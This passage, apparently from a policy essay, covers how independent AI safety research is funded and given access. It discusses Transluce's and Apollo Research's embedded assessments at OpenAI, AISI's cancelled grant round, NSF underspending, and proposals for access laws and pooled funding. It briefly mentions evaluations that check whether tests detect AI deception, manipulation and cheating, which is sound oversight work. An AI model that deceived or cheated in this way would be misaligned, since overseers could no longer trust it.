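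*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, contains the most detailed published terms. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

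Transluce is allowed to study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. If the worst dangers can arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, Transluce could find such a danger and be unable to tell the public.

Apollo Research negotiated a useful limit on OpenAI's ability to request redactions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may report the refusal.

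| Assessment | What the assessors can study | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessors can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews, but not unreleased models | Any non-public information | That the company redacted evidence, and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from December 2026 | A handful of models, unedited reasoning and selected internal tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected the conclusions |
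| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions |

Goodfire's specialists will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make the models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

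These are private arrangements. The companies chose the assessors and agreed the terms with them. No public funder is in charge, and no legislature approved the rules. The arrangements matter to public programmes because AISI also relies on companies' consent to study unreleased models. A minister's backing may help AISI negotiate, but a company can still offer a lot of access in return for a veto over part of the report. A public body that accepts such an offer should at least publish the terms, as Transluce did.

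### Money that did not arrive

Politics can interrupt research as effectively as a company can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026 that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open that summer, but they never did. In a later notice on the project's website, AISI said it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. The notice gives no reason.

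The government gave AISI an extra £120 million in October, so a general shortage of money does not obviously explain the change, although that money was meant for testing and standards. AISI may have wanted to see what the first 60 projects produced, or it may have lacked the staff to guide another hundred applicants. The change hurt researchers who had planned around the announcement. The 41 teams that lost at the final stage had already written full applications with AISI's help, and many could have improved them for a second attempt. Winners with the usual one-year grant will need new money from early 2027.

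AISI has also lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who moved to Resolution, a non-profit with a $160 million grant. That is about £120 million, as much as the October increase for the whole of AISI and more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. Irving helped to invent "debate", a way of supervising advanced AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them.

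The research may stay as open after the move, since a non-profit can publish without a minister's approval. A non-profit may also be able to pay more than a government department. But the British government has lost somebody who could judge whether a proposal on supervising advanced AI made sense, and a bigger budget cannot quickly replace that knowledge. Reuters reported in October that officials from the US government's AI testing centre were to move to the White House, which takes their expertise closer to politics.

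The clearest evidence of political interruption comes from the US National Science Foundation, which ended the 2026 financial year with more than $1 billion unspent, according to AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026). It committed $6.4 billion to research that year, 23% less than in 2025. The number of awards fell from 10,937 in 2024 to 8,647 in 2025 and 6,218 in 2026, a drop of 43% in two years.

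Congress had not cut the money. The foundation has two years to spend its research budget, but it carried over more than usual. A spokesperson said it had kept the funds for priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". *Nature* had reported earlier in the year that about $1 billion was going to a White House programme of research challenges. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, spent its whole outside research budget of around $34 billion. Noam Ross, whose organisation Grant Witness tracks federal grants, told AIP that the difference showed how much Congress's directions in spending laws matter.

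These figures cover all the sciences, so they do not measure how much AI safety research was lost, but they illustrate how a government can change what scientists study without censoring anyone. Even if the foundation left its publication rules unchanged, a professor whose proposal went unfunded would have nothing to publish.

### When the government is the subject

Governance research may embarrass the ministry that funds it. Most safety research does not raise this problem, because a flaw in a model embarrasses the company that built it. For example, if a ministry asked an academic whether its voluntary testing agreements with AI companies work, and the academic found that the companies ignore them, the ministry would have to publish proof that its own policy had failed.

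Under the Alignment Project's terms, DSIT could end a grant at short notice, which gives cautious academics a reason to soften their conclusions. Funding probably has a bigger effect earlier, when researchers choose their questions. They know what officials want to learn, and may decide that proposing a study of whether AISI's reports change ministers' decisions isn't worth a month's work. The funder then has no proposal to reject. The AI Risk Observatory, one of the governance studies AISI has funded, examined what companies wrote about AI. A similar study of government departments' own use of AI would better test the funder's tolerance of scrutiny.

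Government money can pay for criticism of government when the officials who spend it cannot dismiss the people who examine their spending. For example, the European Court of Auditors, an EU institution, warned publicly about the rising cost of Europe's share of ITER. The Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress rather than the president, compared federal energy research unfavourably with Apollo.

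University research in Britain has some protection from political interference. Under a 2017 law, ministers must have regard to the Haldane principle, that experts, not ministers, should decide which individual research proposals to fund. The law applies to UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of university science. AISI is part of a ministry, DSIT, so its grants lack that protection. This matters little for safety research, because AISI's specialists are good judges of it. But studies of AISI, DSIT or the government's AI policy would be more independent if UK Research and Innovation funded them, or if Parliament paid for them directly.

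Philanthropic foundations could also fund these studies, and they have no ministry to protect. But the few donors who dominate the field have their own views on AI policy, and some have a financial stake in AI companies.

### What would make programmes more dependable

Longer budgets are the simplest improvement. Suppose a project needs four years and the team must renew its funding each year, with an 80% chance of success each time. It needs three renewals, so its chance of finishing is 0.8³, or about 51%. If the funder commits the full sum at the start, the team does not have to spend part of every year looking for money, and the funder can still stop a failing project.

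A multi-year budget for an agency does not guarantee multi-year grants for researchers. The National Science Foundation's two-year spending window is meant to give it flexibility, but the administration used that flexibility to hold money back. AISI had a four-year settlement and still did not open its second funding round. Legislators who provide multi-year money should therefore require the agency to award a minimum amount each year, and an agency that cancels a round it has announced should have to explain why.

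Pooling company money would weaken each donor's influence. Companies would pay cash into a common fund for a fixed period, and a board without company employees would choose the projects. The Alignment Project works only partly like this, because each funder could apply its own criteria. A voluntary pool of that size would lose a fifth of its income if OpenAI withdrew. A compulsory levy would provide steadier income. One-tenth of 1% of Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses would have raised about $12 million, and a similar charge on every large developer could support a fair-sized grant programme. Companies would lobby over the rate, though, and the fund would benefit financially when the industry grew.

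Credits and computing are harder to pool, because an OpenAI credit can't be spent at Anthropic. A board can still choose projects before it knows which credits are available, and keep enough cash to pay for the work that credits don't cover. The biosecurity laboratory could adopt this rule before it appoints its first scientists.

Access is harder to secure than money, and a legal right to it would help most. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what METR could not publish. A subpoena might settle what happened in one company in one year, but scientists need repeated access on known terms. The European Commission's power to demand access to models is closer to what they need.

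A drawback of compulsion is that a company may hand over only what the law requires and have a lawyer present at every interview. Anthropic, by contrast, voluntarily gave METR more than METR had expected. A law should therefore set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

A right to examine a model does not include a right to publish the results. A good access law would list the grounds for redaction, such as a security flaw or a method that would speed up rivals, and require the company to justify each redaction to an independent official. Some evidence would still stay secret, but a second team could examine the same material and publish whether it reached the same conclusion. If AISI had seen everything that METR saw at Anthropic and independently reached a figure near two, the public would have a much better reason to believe that figure.

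Separating funders from regulators would remove another pressure on researchers. A researcher who hopes for another contract from the EU's AI Office has a reason not to criticise the law that the Office enforces. Congress separated similar roles in 1974, when it split up the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. US CAISI has a milder form of the Commission's conflict, because it also has to defend the companies whose models it tests.

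AISI is not a regulator, so a company can show it a flaw without giving evidence to a body that might fine it. That encourages companies to be open, but it would be dangerous if a regulator never heard about serious problems. The two bodies need a written rule on what AISI must pass on, and companies should know the rule before they grant access. The biosecurity laboratory also needs such a rule, because the British medicines regulator will work with it on regulating drugs designed by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from those drugs, so the regulator should also take advice from scientists who do not depend on the two companies' credits.
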